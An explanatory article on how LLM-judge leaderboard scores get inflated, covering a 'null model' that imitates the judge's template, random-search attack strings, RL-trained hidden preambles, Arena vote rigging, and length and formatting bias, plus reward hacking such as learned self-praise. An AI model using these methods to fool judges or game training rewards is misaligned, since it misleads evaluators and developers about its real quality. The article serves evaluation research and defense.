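# Deliberate Leaderboard Cheating and Implicit Optimization Toward LLM Judges

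## What is an LLM judge, and in what two ways can its scores be inflated?

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) that scores the answers of other language models or picks the better of two. Researchers began using LLM judges in 2023 because multiple-choice tests could not grade the open-ended answers chatbots had begun to write, and human raters were too slow and expensive. Public leaderboards now rank models by judges' verdicts, and developers use such verdicts to compare versions of a model and to train new ones.

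A judge's score is inflated when it rises without a matching improvement in the answers. This can happen in two ways. In deliberate cheating, someone submits outputs designed to make the judge err rather than to answer better. In implicit optimization, a developer's ordinary choices of data, training method and model version gradually move the model toward the judge's preferences, whether or not the developer knows it.

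### How a judge produces a score

A program pastes a user's prompt and one or more answers into a fixed template, adds grading instructions, and sends the text to the judge model. The judge returns a verdict, often with a written reason. Li, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs-as-Judges*, distinguish three forms of judging: pointwise, where the judge scores a single answer; pairwise, where it chooses between two; and listwise, where it ranks a set. A judge may give one answer a 5 and another a 4, then fail to pick the first when it compares them directly. It may also choose X over Y and Y over Z without choosing X over Z.

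Pairwise choice picks up small differences better than single scores do, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models, so comparing twenty models takes 190 pairs. Single scores require fewer judgments. However, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), the first systematic study of LLM judges, pointed out that single scores are likely to shift more when the judge model changes.

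Many leaderboards avoid the growing number of pairs by comparing every model with one fixed baseline model. A model's win rate is the share of prompts on which the judge prefers its answer to the baseline's. Some judges give a probability instead of a yes or no, so *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) defines the win rate as 100 times the average probability, over all prompts, that the judge prefers the model's answer. If a judge gives probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 for a model's answers to three prompts, the win rate is 60%. The baseline scores 50% against itself by construction, so a win rate only has meaning relative to that baseline and judge.

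### Three judged benchmarks and a human yardstick

AlpacaEval 2.0 has 805 prompts, which its makers chose to resemble what people typed into the web demo of Alpaca, an early instruction-following model. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, is both the baseline and the judge. The main score is a win rate, statistically corrected for answer length.

Arena-Hard (or Arena-Hard-Auto) has 500 harder prompts. To choose them, Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, had GPT-4 Turbo rate 200,000 prompts from real users on seven qualities, such as specificity and technical accuracy, and sampled from the topics that scored well. The judge writes its own solution to each prompt, then rates on a five-point scale whether it prefers the model's answer or an older GPT-4's. It judges each prompt twice, with the order of the answers reversed, for a total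 of 1,000 judgments per model.

MT-Bench is the smallest, with 80 questions in eight categories such as writing, math and coding. Each question has a follow-up, so a model writes 160 replies. In the usual version, the judge marks each reply out of 10 without comparing it to a baseline, and the final score is the average.

Chatbot Arena uses human judges. A visitor to the website types any prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models side by side, and votes for one, for a tie, or for "both are bad". The models' names appear only after the vote. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) turns the votes into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical method for paired contests. The method finds the ratings that best match the votes, assuming that a model with rating a beats one with rating b with probability 1 / (1 + e^(b − a)). Two models with equal ratings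 are equally likely to win, and a model rated one point higher than its opponent wins about 73% of the time.

The site had about 240,000 votes by January 2024. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) put the total at more than 3 million a little over a year later. The site has since become a company, Arena. Constantin (2026) reported in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that every major lab used its leaderboard and that its paid evaluation service had reached $100 million in annualized revenue.

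Developers of judged benchmarks check their rankings against Arena's, but its votes are an imperfect measure of quality. Dubois and colleagues call them a "silver standard" because internet users may reward surface features over things that are hard to check, such as factual accuracy. Voters' standards also change over time. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyzes 1.26 million votes on pairs of models that had not changed between May 2023 and August 2024. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes, which averaged 17.1%, rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In 2024, when most of the votes were cast, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend. Human votes therefore measure which of two models is better more consistently than they measure whether either is good enough.

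### Why judges replaced most human rating

Collecting enough human votes on a new model can take weeks or even months, according to *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024). AlpacaEval's package page says a full run takes under three minutes and costs less than $10. Li, Chiang and colleagues estimate the cost per model at $10 for MT-Bench and $20 for Arena-Hard, and list Chatbot Arena's only as "Very High". A developer can therefore run an LLM judge after every training experiment, which nobody could do with live human voters.

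The low cost of LLM judges would matter little if they disagreed with people. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues collected about 3,000 votes on MT-Bench answers from 58 expert raters, mostly graduate students, and compared them with GPT-4's verdicts. On first-turn answers, GPT-4 agreed with a human 85% of the time, while two humans agreed with each other 81% of the time. These figures exclude ties and cases where GPT-4's verdict changed when the order of the answers was swapped. With those included, agreement was 66% between GPT-4 and humans and 63% between humans, compared with 33% for random choice.

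On average, the judge did about as well as a second person, but agreement rose from about 70% for pairs of models with similar win rates to nearly 100% for pairs with very different ones. Its verdicts were therefore least reliable for closely matched models, where a leaderboard depends on them most.

An LLM judge's rankings of whole models are more reliable than its single verdicts, because errors on individual prompts partly cancel. The usual measure is Spearman correlation, which equals 1 when two lists put the models in the same order. Dubois and colleagues report a correlation of 0.98 between length-corrected AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena across 38 models. Li, Chiang and colleagues found 0.92 for the same benchmark, 0.93 for Arena-Hard and 0.90 for MT-Bench across twenty top Arena models.

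These numbers are impressive, but they describe models that already existed. A feature that correlates with quality today, such as visible thoroughness, can stop correlating with it once developers optimize for it. AlpacaEval's own documentation warns against replacing human evaluation with the benchmark in high-stakes decisions such as whether to release a model.

### The same judges as a source of reward

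*FairJudge* (2026), a paper on making judges less biased, lists two uses for them: evaluating models and aligning models with people's preferences. Alignment is often done through reinforcement learning. The model being trained, called the policy, writes several answers to a prompt, and a reward signal gives each answer a number, which is the training algorithm's only measure of quality. The algorithm then adjusts the policy's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) to make high-reward answers more likely and low-reward answers less likely, while a penalty keeps the policy from moving too far from where it started. This process repeats over many prompts.

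In math and coding, a program can often compute the reward by checking the final answer or running the code. Creative writing and health advice can't be checked this way, so developers have an LLM judge grade each answer against a rubric, a written list of criteria. Any flaw in the judge then becomes a flaw in the reward, and the model being trained can score higher by exploiting it, which is called reward hacking. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) formally defines reward hacking as a rise during training in the part of the score that comes from the judge's biases, while true quality stays flat or falls.

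### Quality, bias and noise

Wang and colleagues' definition rests on a simple decomposition, which applies to leaderboards as well as to training:

judge score = true quality + judge bias + noise

Noise is random error that varies between judgments. Bias consistently moves scores in one direction for reasons unrelated to quality. Position bias, a preference based on the order in which answers appear, is easy to demonstrate. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues had one model write two similar answers to each question, then showed them to three LLM judges of the time in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders in 65% of cases and Anthropic's Claude-v1 in only 23.8%. Most of the inconsistent verdicts favored whichever answer came first. Evaluators can cancel this bias by running both orders. A bias toward a feature of the text itself, such as length, is harder to remove, and a model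 can learn to produce that feature.

In an invented example, models A and B both have a true quality of 50 on a 100-point scale, and the judge starts with no bias toward either. A's developer improves the model's reasoning, which adds 2 points of quality and no bias. B's developer changes the model's style, which adds no quality but earns 6 points of bias, all of it score inflation. Ignoring noise, the judge now gives A 52 and B 56, so it ranks B first by 4 points even though B is the worse model by 2.

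Adding more prompts does not correct the ranking, because averaging reduces noise but not bias. Suppose noise has a standard deviation of 20 points on a single prompt and is independent across judgments. Averaged over 805 prompts, it shrinks to about 0.7 points per model, or about 1 point for the difference between two models. B's 4-point lead is then about four standard errors, which is statistically significant by any ordinary test. A larger benchmark would only make the wrong ranking look more certain. If both models had gained the same 6 points from bias, the ranking would have been correct and only the scores would have been too high.

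Nobody observes true quality directly, so researchers use human votes as a proxy. Human voters have biases too, so comparing a judge's scores with their votes reveals only the biases they do not share with the judge. AlpacaEval originally did not correct for length because its human raters also preferred longer answers. After the benchmark became a leaderboard, it turned out that models could exploit the judge's preference further than they could probably have exploited a person's.

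### What separates the two routes

Both routes raise the bias term. They differ most obviously in intent. A cheater wants the judge to make a mistake, whereas a developer on the implicit route usually wants a better model and trusts the judge to measure progress. A cheater can also put the trick in the output text, and the same text would work just as well in another submission. Implicit optimization changes the model's weights, so the style the judge favors appears in new answers to every prompt, including those from ordinary users. The routes also tend to differ in whether a person reading the outputs would notice anything wrong.

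The standard example of deliberate cheating is the null model, a program that returns the same text for every prompt. Zheng, Pang and colleagues built one that reached a length-corrected win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0. The trick was entirely in the text, and anyone who read two of its answers would have seen that something was wrong.

An early result from Zheng, Chiang and colleagues shows how implicit optimization toward a judge can begin. They trained a small model, LLaMA-7B, on about 3,000 selected conversations, and its MT-Bench score under GPT-4 rose from 2.74 to 5.95. Training on the full set of conversations, about 77 times as much text, gave 6.00. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, the model trained on the small set scored 37.3 and the one trained on the full set scored 47.1. The researchers concluded that a small dataset can quickly teach a model a style that GPT-4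 prefers. Much of the rise from 2.74 was surely real, since the original model could hardly hold a conversation, and MMLU does not measure conversation. Still, a developer watching only the judge's score would have had little reason to use the larger dataset. Nobody had tried to fool GPT-4, and the answers would have looked normal.

These two cases are opposites on all three counts, but other cases mix them. Wang and colleagues deliberately gave a policy a flawed reward, which increased whenever a second judge detected that an answer praised itself. No attacker wrote the self-praise that resulted. The policy learned it through ordinary training and stored it in its weights, yet a reader could spot it at once. Wang and colleagues also cite reports of self-praise from training runs where nobody had planted a flaw. Conversely, Zheng, Pang and colleagues warn that a determined cheater could use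 a language model to write cheating responses much harder to notice than theirs. A developer who knows which answers the judge favors, and picks training data accordingly, also acts with some intent but leaves nothing odd in the text.

Zheng, Pang and colleagues conclude from the null model that automatic benchmarks urgently need defenses against cheating. The opposing view is that few developers would submit anything so easy to expose, while many tune their models while checking a judge's score. On this view, defenses against malicious submitters could work perfectly and still leave most score inflation in place.

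## How far can a submitter who sets out to cheat get?

The null model built by Zheng, Pang and colleagues is a useful test of deliberate cheating because its output never answers the prompt, so every win is the judge's error.

The researchers also gave themselves a harder task than a real cheater would face. Their cheater can send text to the judge through an ordinary API but can't inspect the judge's weights and never sees the benchmark's prompts. But AlpacaEval's prompts are public, and its documentation includes the code for downloading all 805.

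### Persuasion failed, but confusion worked

Zheng and colleagues first tried to persuade the judge, GPT-4 Turbo, with dozens of self-praising replies written by ChatGPT, some of which claimed to meet every grading criterion. These replies won less than 1% of comparisons. Replies containing only a string of characters optimized to sway the judge did not work either.

Cheating did work when the submitted text made the judge misread its prompt. The judge's template uses headings and other markup to separate the user's question from the answers, and a submission can contain the same markup because it is ordinary text. Zheng and colleagues wrote a reply that imitated the template's layout so closely that GPT-4 could no longer identify which texts it was comparing. When the reply was in its usual place, the judge's position bias then made it win. The researchers arranged the text so that it also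 won when the order was reversed.

This hand-written reply had a length-corrected win rate of 76.8% before any optimization. The contrast with the persuasive replies shows that the trick worked by making GPT-4 misread the template, not by appealing to a preference for a certain kind of answer. When GPT-4 read the template correctly, it recognized irrelevant answers as bad. A developer adjusting a model's style would be very unlikely to produce such a text by accident, so the null model's score is little evidence of how much ordinary tuning could inflate scores.

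The researchers then added a short string in front of the reply and improved it by random search. At each step they changed part of the string, queried the judge, and kept the change if the judge became more likely to pick the null model. For AlpacaEval they ran 384 steps on ten prompts from UltraFeedback, a separate public dataset. That is about 3,840 comparisons, or twice as many if they tested both orders. AlpacaEval costs under $10 for 805 comparisons, so the search would have cost less than $100 either way.

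The table compares the null model with the best genuine entries recorded before October 2024.

| Benchmark | Hand-written reply | After random search | Best genuine entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, length-corrected win rate | 76.8% | 86.5% | 57.5% verified, 78.5% community |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, raw win rate | 59.5% | 76.9% | 51.3% verified, 77.6% community |
| Arena-Hard-Auto, win rate | 67.2% | 83.0% | 82.6% |
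| MT-Bench, score out of 10 | 7.75 | 9.55 | 8.96 |

The null model's lead is less clear than its 86.5% score makes it look. Its raw win rate on AlpacaEval is just below that of the best community entry, and the benchmark's length correction adds almost ten points because its reply is short. On Arena-Hard, the difference between 83.0% and 82.6% is well within the margin of error. The MT-Bench figure covers only first-turn replies, while the benchmark's usual score averages two turns. Still, a program that doesn't answer the questions should be at the bottom of all these rankings.

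### Verified and community entries

AlpacaEval's leaderboard has two kinds of entries. For a community entry, the model's developers run the benchmark themselves and upload the model's outputs and the judge's verdicts. For a verified entry, an AlpacaEval maintainer generates the outputs and runs the judge. The maintainers don't have the resources to verify every model, so they only verify those in the top five.

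The best verified score, 57.5%, matches GPT-4 Omni's, an OpenAI model from May 2024. The best community score belongs to a system built on Gemma 2 9B, a much smaller model from Google. Klu's *What is AlpacaEval?*, a reference page on the benchmark, lists that system among the non-adversarial submissions, and there is no evidence that it used trick text. The 21-point gap between the two scores therefore does not measure cheating. It is hard to believe that the Gemma system was that much better than GPT-4 Omni, but tuning toward the judge is a likelier explanation than trick text.

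Verification would expose a null model immediately, since the maintainer would get the same text back 805 times.

### Do hidden prompts help?

Zheng and colleagues repeated the attack with two of Meta's open models, Llama-3 8B and 70B, as judges. The hand-written reply achieved win rates of only 2.9% and 0.4%. The researchers tentatively suggest that these models are harder to mislead because they follow instructions less well than GPT-4. But a longer random search, of 8,192 steps, raised the win rates to 95.4% and 95.1%.

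When the search could use the actual test prompts, the win rates reached 99.8% and 99.4%, so hiding the prompts lowered them by only about four percentage points. The small difference is unsurprising, because seeing the questions does little to improve a reply that ignores them. Secret prompts can help with the separate problem of developers training on the test questions.

With the 70B model as judge, a meaningless reply could beat GPT-4 Turbo's answers 95% of the time. Yet on ordinary answers, the model agreed with the majority of human raters 68.8% of the time, compared with 69.2% for AlpacaEval's GPT-4 judge. Agreement with human raters is the usual test of a judge, and it did not reveal this weakness.

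### Two filters that failed

One possible defense is to keep the judge's real template secret and publish only paraphrases of it. Zheng and colleagues had ChatGPT write four paraphrases of AlpacaEval's template, ran the random search on those, and tested the result on the official version. The null model still had a 92.1% win rate. However, the judge in this test was Llama-3 8B, where imitating the template had barely raised the win rate and the search had produced nearly all of the gain. The test doesn't show whether a secret template would protect GPT-4, where the imitation mattered most.

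The other defense was a perplexity filter. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, and garbled attack strings tend to have high values. *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?* (2024) describes an earlier attack that added a fixed phrase to existing answers, and a perplexity check detected it fairly well. Zheng and colleagues set their threshold at the highest perplexity among GPT-4 Turbo's answers, so the filter would never reject the baseline. The hand-written reply passed this filter, and although a stricter threshold might catch it, that would also reject some honest answers.

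Neither defense checks whether all of a submission's answers are identical, the null model's most obvious feature, though a few lines of code could do it. But the researchers also attached their cheating text to real answers from GPT-3.5 and got win rates above 90%, so a cheater doesn't have to submit identical answers. A more direct remedy would be to remove anything resembling template markup before the judge reads a submission. That might have stopped the hand-written reply, though probably not the strings that random search found for the Llama judges.

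### Newer judges

The judge in the main experiment dates from 2023. According to Klu, AlpacaEval's software has offered GPT-4.1 as an optional judge since August 2025, but the official leaderboard still uses GPT-4 Turbo's verdicts and has not changed since December 27, 2024. Arena-Hard-Auto now uses GPT-4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 as judges, according to SourcePulse's project summary, *arena-hard-auto*. No published work appears to have repeated the null-model experiment with GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.5 as the judge.

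Results from other attacks give little reason to assume that newer judges are safe. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) tested ten judges and found that no model family resisted every attack and that reasoning models had no consistent advantage. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that GPT-4o can accept a single punctuation mark as a correct answer up to 35% of the time. The best models of late 2026 are well ahead of these judges, but how well they resist such attacks is an open question.

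### Raising scores with normal-looking answers

A cheater who accepts a smaller gain can be much harder to catch. In *Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning*, Alazraki, Tan and colleagues (2025) left the answering model unchanged and trained a second model to write preambles, which are instructions placed before the user's question. The judge sees the answer but not the preamble.

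For each training question, the second model writes two preambles. The answering model responds once with each, and the judge scores both responses from 1 to 10. Training then minimizes

(R₁ − R₂ − β(d₁ − d₂))²

where R₁ and R₂ are the judge's scores, and d₁ and d₂ are the changes in the log-probability of each preamble since training began. The loss is zero when β(d₁ − d₂) equals the difference in scores, so the preamble that earned the higher score becomes more likely. The constant β controls how far the preambles may drift from what the untrained model would write. The researchers set it to 0.03, which means that a one-point difference in score pushes d₁ − d₂ toward 1/0.03, or about 33. That is a very weak restraint. The preambles for Llama often repeated phrases and made little sense to a human reader, while those for Command, a family of models from the company Cohere, mostly resembled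 outlines for a good answer. Both kinds raised scores.

Cohere's Command R+ was the judge during training. Under this judge, the preambles raised the average MT-Bench score of the small Command R7B from 7.29 to 7.93. The larger Command R gained 0.35 points and Llama 3.1 70B gained 0.16. The preambles also raised Command R7B's scores by 0.31 to 0.49 points under GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku, which were not used as judges in training.

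The answers themselves were no better. Accuracy on math and reasoning questions was 45.9% without the preambles and 44.2% with them. Expert raters, who did not know which answers came from the attacked model, gave average ratings of 6.22 and 6.24. Alazraki and colleagues suggest that the judge may have rewarded a neater layout, since the attacked model's answers tended to divide their reasoning into sections with headings.

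They also asked 16 annotators who knew about the possible attacks to pick out the manipulated answers. The annotators flagged 14% of the preamble answers and 12% of the untouched ones, but caught at least 95% of the answers in which older attacks had inserted stock phrases. A perplexity filter missed 90% of the preamble answers.

The gains are far smaller than the null model's. On Arena-Hard, the preambles added 1.2 points out of 100 under GPT-4, the benchmark's standard judge at the time. That is about the benchmark's margin of error, although it could still be enough to rank a model above a close rival.

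AlpacaEval's verification would probably not catch this attack. The maintainers run a script from the developer that calls the developer's own API, so a preamble hidden behind the API would still be applied. The resulting answers would also look like the product of ordinary tuning, because a developer who improved a system prompt while watching a judge's score might end up with much the same preamble without intending to cheat.

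### Steering human votes

Chatbot Arena's main ranking uses votes from people instead of an LLM judge, and people can vote dishonestly. A cheater first has to work out which model wrote each anonymous answer. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) showed that this is easy. Asking a model who it is often works, but Arena filters out votes when a model's name appears. The researchers instead collected 50 answers from each model to each prompt in a set and trained a simple classifier on the words in those answers. With the best prompts, it identified a target model with more than 95% accuracy.

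Half of the answers in that test came from the target. On Arena, where a given model writes only about 1% of the answers, a 5% error rate would produce more false alarms than correct identifications. The attack still worked when the researchers simulated it on Arena's past votes and allowed for such errors. Moving a model up one place within the top five took between 322 and 1,236 votes. Moving the fifth-ranked model to first took 3,127 votes. That required about 206,000 prompts, because the site chooses models at random and rarely picks the target.

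*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang et al., 2025) describes a more efficient method. The Bradley–Terry model fits all ratings together, so a vote between two other models can also change the target's rank. If the model just above the target loses to a third model, its rating falls and the target may overtake it. By rigging every vote they cast, not just the roughly 1% that involve the target, Min and colleagues could improve a model's rank with only hundreds of votes. This was also a simulation, based on about 1.7 million past votes.

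The cost of such an attack depends on the site's defenses. The Google and university team estimated that it would cost $440 if the site had none, with almost all of the money going toward building the classifier. Arena already had bot protection, limits on how fast people could vote, and checks for malicious users. After the researchers reported the problem in August 2024, Arena began adding reCAPTCHA tests and logins.

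The team also proposed rejecting repeated prompts, which would force an attacker to build a new classifier for every prompt, at about $2.20 each. If all 206,000 prompts had to be different, moving from fifth place to first would cost about $450,000. Checking for suspicious voting patterns is less reliable, because a cheater can consult the public ranking and vote like everyone else whenever the target is absent. Arena could expose such cheaters by publishing slightly altered ratings, but that would make its leaderboard less accurate.

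People with no connection to an AI company now have a motive to cheat, because they can bet on leaderboard rankings. *Will prediction markets turn your platform into a bot target*, a post by the security company Castle, describes a bet on the website Polymarket about which company will have the best AI model at the end of 2026. Arena's text leaderboard at noon Eastern Time on December 31 will decide the outcome. Castle also notes that the earlier simulations don't show what manipulating Arena would cost today.

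### Has anyone been caught?

There is no documented case of a developer secretly using judge-confusing text to climb a leaderboard. The null model tops AlpacaEval's official results file at 86.46%, but its entry is labeled "adversarial". The nearest known case is a version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick on Arena in 2025, which was tuned to appeal to human voters and not to trick a judge. In a statement quoted by the blogger Willison (2025), Arena said that Meta should have made clear that it had customized the model "to optimize for human preference".

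Whether anyone has rigged votes is a little less clear. Arena told the Google and university team that it knew of no attempts to manipulate its leaderboard. An anonymous forum user has since claimed to have made money by rigging votes before a bet on the rankings. Arena disputed that the method could have worked, and the claim remains unconfirmed.

The lack of known cases is fairly good evidence that crude tricks are rare, because anyone can read the outputs behind AlpacaEval's entries. It is much weaker evidence that tuned preambles are rare, because even annotators looking for an attack could barely tell them from normal answers.

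## How do longer and better-formatted answers win without better content?

LLM judges favor long and heavily formatted answers partly because such answers are often better. A reply that covers more of a question tends to run longer, and a numbered list can make instructions easier to follow. But a judge that has learned this pattern will also favor such answers when the extra words and headings add nothing. A model trained or selected on that judge's verdicts can then raise its score by writing more.

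### From human ratings to judges to models

Longer answers also tend to win when people are the judges. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), a paper from Meta and New York University, used 3,200 pairs of answers from OpenAssistant, an open dataset of human-ranked conversations. Excluding 223 pairs whose answers were within ten words of each other in length, people preferred the longer answer 64% of the time. Many of those longer answers surely deserved to win, but the data record only which answer won, and a model can learn to write longer answers far more easily than it can learn to be right more often.

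In *Why are model arena leaderboards dominated by slop?*, the blogger Goedecke suggests that people reward length because they often can't tell which of two good models gave the more accurate answer. Goedecke asked two models about Lord Cornwallis's policies in British India and got two long replies that broadly agreed but stressed different points, and neither was obviously better. A voter comparing such replies may judge them by what is easy to see, such as the number of facts or a friendly tone.

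Most LLM judges are chatbots that their developers tuned on human preferences, so they probably inherit some of this habit. Developers then pass it on when they use a judge to choose training data or to decide which version of a model to keep. The Meta and New York University team used a judge to choose between versions even in a paper about length bias. They saved a version of their model every 200 training steps, had GPT-4 Turbo compare its answers with the previous version's using AlpacaEval's prompt, and stopped training if the win rate fell. They added length limits to part of the test, which reduced the risk somewhat. Without such limits, a judge that favors long answers gives a small advantage to whichever version writes more.

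### What one sentence did to AlpacaEval

Dubois and colleagues showed how much a judge's score could depend on length. They ran six models on AlpacaEval three times each: once normally, once told to answer in as much detail as possible, and once told to be concise but still include everything necessary. The table gives win rates for four of the models, with the raw rate first in each cell and the length-corrected rate second.

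| Model | Told to be concise | Normal | Told to give detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9% → 41.9% | 50.0% → 50.0% | 64.3% → 51.6% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4% → 21.6% | 15.8% → 30.2% | 23.2% → 33.8% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% → 18.2% | 15.7% → 25.3% | 24.4% → 30.3% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% → 23.0% | 18.3% → 23.7% | 24.6% → 23.2% |

GPT-4 Turbo is the benchmark's baseline, so its normal score is always 50%. Changing one sentence of its instructions moved its raw win rate by 41 points, more than the 34 points that normally separated it from the older GPT-4. Claude 2.1 could also overtake the older GPT-4 just by being told to give more detail.

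Some of the 41 points may reflect better content, since a model asked for detail may add useful facts and a model asked to be brief may drop something the user needed. No human raters compared these answers, so the experiment can't separate better content from score inflation. It does show that a developer could raise a score more by making answers longer than by building a much better model.

### How the length correction works

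Dubois and colleagues wanted to know what a model's win rate would be if its answers were as long as the baseline's. They estimated this with a logistic regression, which predicts the probability that the judge prefers the model's answer to a given prompt:

P(win) = logistic[ (θₘ − θ_b) + φ · tanh(Δ / σ) + (ψₘ − ψ_b) · γₓ ]

The logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Its input here has three parts:

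- **Model term:** θₘ − θ_b is the general difference in strength between the model m and the baseline b.
- **Length term:** Δ is the model's answer length minus the baseline's, and σ is the standard deviation of that difference across prompts. The coefficient φ, fitted separately for each model, measures how strongly length affects the verdicts. The tanh function levels off, from 0.76 at one standard deviation to 0.96 at two, because going from long to very long should matter less than going from short to long.
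- **Instruction term:** γₓ describes how hard prompt x is for the baseline, and ψₘ − ψ_b describes how differently the model responds to that difficulty.

After fitting the regression, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and average the predicted probabilities over all prompts to get the length-corrected win rate.

In an invented example that leaves out the instruction term, the model term is −0.4, meaning the model is weaker than the baseline, and φ is 0.8. If the model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, the length term is 0.8 × 0.76, or about 0.61. The sum is 0.21, which the logistic function turns into a raw win rate of about 55%. If the answers were the same length, the length term would be zero and the win rate would be about 40%, so the model wins more than half the time here only because its answer is longer.

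On the real benchmark, the correction narrowed GPT-4 Turbo's range from 22.9–64.3% to 41.9–51.6% and raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98. The higher correlation suggests that the correction removed more bias than real differences in quality, but the evidence is not conclusive, since the improvement had a p-value of 0.07 with 38 models. Arena's votes were also not corrected for length at the time, so a benchmark could match them partly by sharing their bias. Agreement with voters is also only one test of a judge. *Style Outweighs Substance* reports that LLM judges' preferences do not correlate with more concrete measures of alignment.

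Mixtral's corrected score was nearly the same whether the instructions asked for concise or detailed answers, but Claude 2.1's was still 12 points higher with the detailed instructions. Either the extra detail improved Claude's answers or the regression missed part of the length effect.

### Which models lost ground

The correction also changed the rankings on the March 2024 leaderboard. Most commercial models wrote shorter answers than the baseline, which averaged 2,049 characters, and moved up. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, which averaged 1,140 characters, climbed twenty places as its win rate rose from 15.8% to 30.2%.

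Three of the leading open models each fell eight places. Their developers had tuned them with PairRM, a small model trained to predict which of two answers people would choose. The models' answers averaged between 2,195 and 2,616 characters. One of these systems wrote sixteen answers to every prompt and submitted the one PairRM ranked highest, which can lengthen the output without changing the underlying model.

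The fall of eight places makes the change look larger than it was. The three systems lost only 2.4 to 4.9 points of win rate, and they dropped in rank mainly because models with shorter answers gained around ten points and passed them. Rank changes can be even more misleading at the bottom of the table, where Guanaco 13B fell twelve places after losing half a point.

Still, the pattern supports the view that models tuned with a preference model had drifted toward length. Dubois and colleagues say it is consistent with open models having exploited AlpacaEval's length bias. The pattern can't show intent, because a developer who deliberately trained for long answers and one who trusted PairRM to recognize good answers could have produced the same model. The leaderboard also can't show whether the length came from PairRM's preferences or from developers checking their AlpacaEval scores as they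 worked. Settling either question would require records of what each team tried and why it kept the version it did.

Correcting for length does not remove other biases that tuning can exploit, such as preference leakage, in which a judge favors models trained on its own output or a related model's.

### Correcting for length opened a new attack

A cheater can exploit the correction by keeping only the model's answers that are clearly better than the baseline's and about as long, and cutting the rest to a few characters. The model then wins with its full answers and loses with the short ones, so a simple regression attributes the losses to length and predicts that the model would win nearly everywhere if its answers were longer.

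Dubois and colleagues tried this with GPT-4's answers. The truncated answers had a raw win rate of 3.7%, which a basic version of the length correction raised to 25.9%. They then added regularization, a penalty that keeps φ small unless the data strongly support a large value, so that the regression attributes poor results to the model before it attributes them to length. This lowered the corrected win rate to 12.2%, still 8.5 points above the raw rate.

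They also compared their method with two others. A length-normalized win rate divides the raw win rate by a function of the average difference in length. A length-balanced win rate averages the win rate on prompts where the model's answer is longer than the baseline's with the win rate on prompts where it is shorter.

| Score | Correlation with Chatbot Arena | Variation across length instructions | Gain from truncation |
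|---|---|---|---|
| Raw win rate | 0.94 | 26% | 0 points |
| Length-controlled | 0.98 | 10% | 8.5 points |
| Length-normalized | 0.96 | 15% | 3.6 points |
| Length-balanced | 0.95 | 15% | 40.8 points |

The length-balanced score is easy to attack because a few long, good answers can make up half of it, no matter how many short, bad ones there are. Length normalization resists truncation best but is worse than the regression on the other two measures. Dubois and colleagues chose the regression partly because its result still behaves like a win rate. For example, swapping the two models turns 40% into 60%.

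The raw win rate doesn't reward a cheater who truncates answers, but it leaves the length bias in place for everyone else. The length correction reduces this bias, which affects nearly every entry, but makes it somewhat possible to gain from truncation, a trick that a reader would notice immediately. This seems a good tradeoff, though the same correction later added almost ten points to the null model's score because its reply was short.

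Ordinary tuning can also raise a length-corrected score. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* trained Meta's Llama 3 8B to obey word limits, then ran it on AlpacaEval with different limits. Its length-corrected win rate varied from 23% to 29%. At the best length, it scored about as well as Mistral Medium, a commercial model. A developer who tried several answer lengths and kept the one with the highest score could gain several points without trick text or anything else a reader would notice. Some of the difference may reflect real quality, since very short answers can leave out useful information.

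The team argues that many prompts have no correct length. "Give me information about Coco Gauff" could call for two sentences or several pages, depending on where the user will read the answer. They gave each of 802 AlpacaEval prompts a word limit, set at the length of the shortest answer from three strong models. An answer over the limit lost automatically, and the judge compared the rest as usual. The April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo exceeded the limit on 49.3% of prompts and won 29.2% of comparisons. Llama 3 70B exceeded it on 10.2% and won 38.5%. Padding an answer can't help much under these rules, but the score mixes the quality of a model's answers with its ability to keep to a word count.

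### Human voters reward style too

Chatbot Arena has a similar problem. In the summer of 2024, GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, ranked above several models that most users considered stronger. Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena* noted the model's distinctive use of lists and line breaks in its contests with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude's refusal of some requests also partly explained the results.

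The site's operators responded with style control, which LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes. They added answer length and the numbers of headers, lists and bold passages to the Bradley–Terry model that produces the ratings. The log-odds that model A beats model B then depend on the difference in their ratings plus each difference in style multiplied by a coefficient. This is meant to remove the effect of style from the ratings.

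Each difference is divided by the total, (A − B) / (A + B), and then put on a standard scale. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens (the word pieces that language models process) have a relative difference of about 0.02, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens have a relative difference of 0.33. AlpacaEval's correction would treat both 20-token gaps alike.

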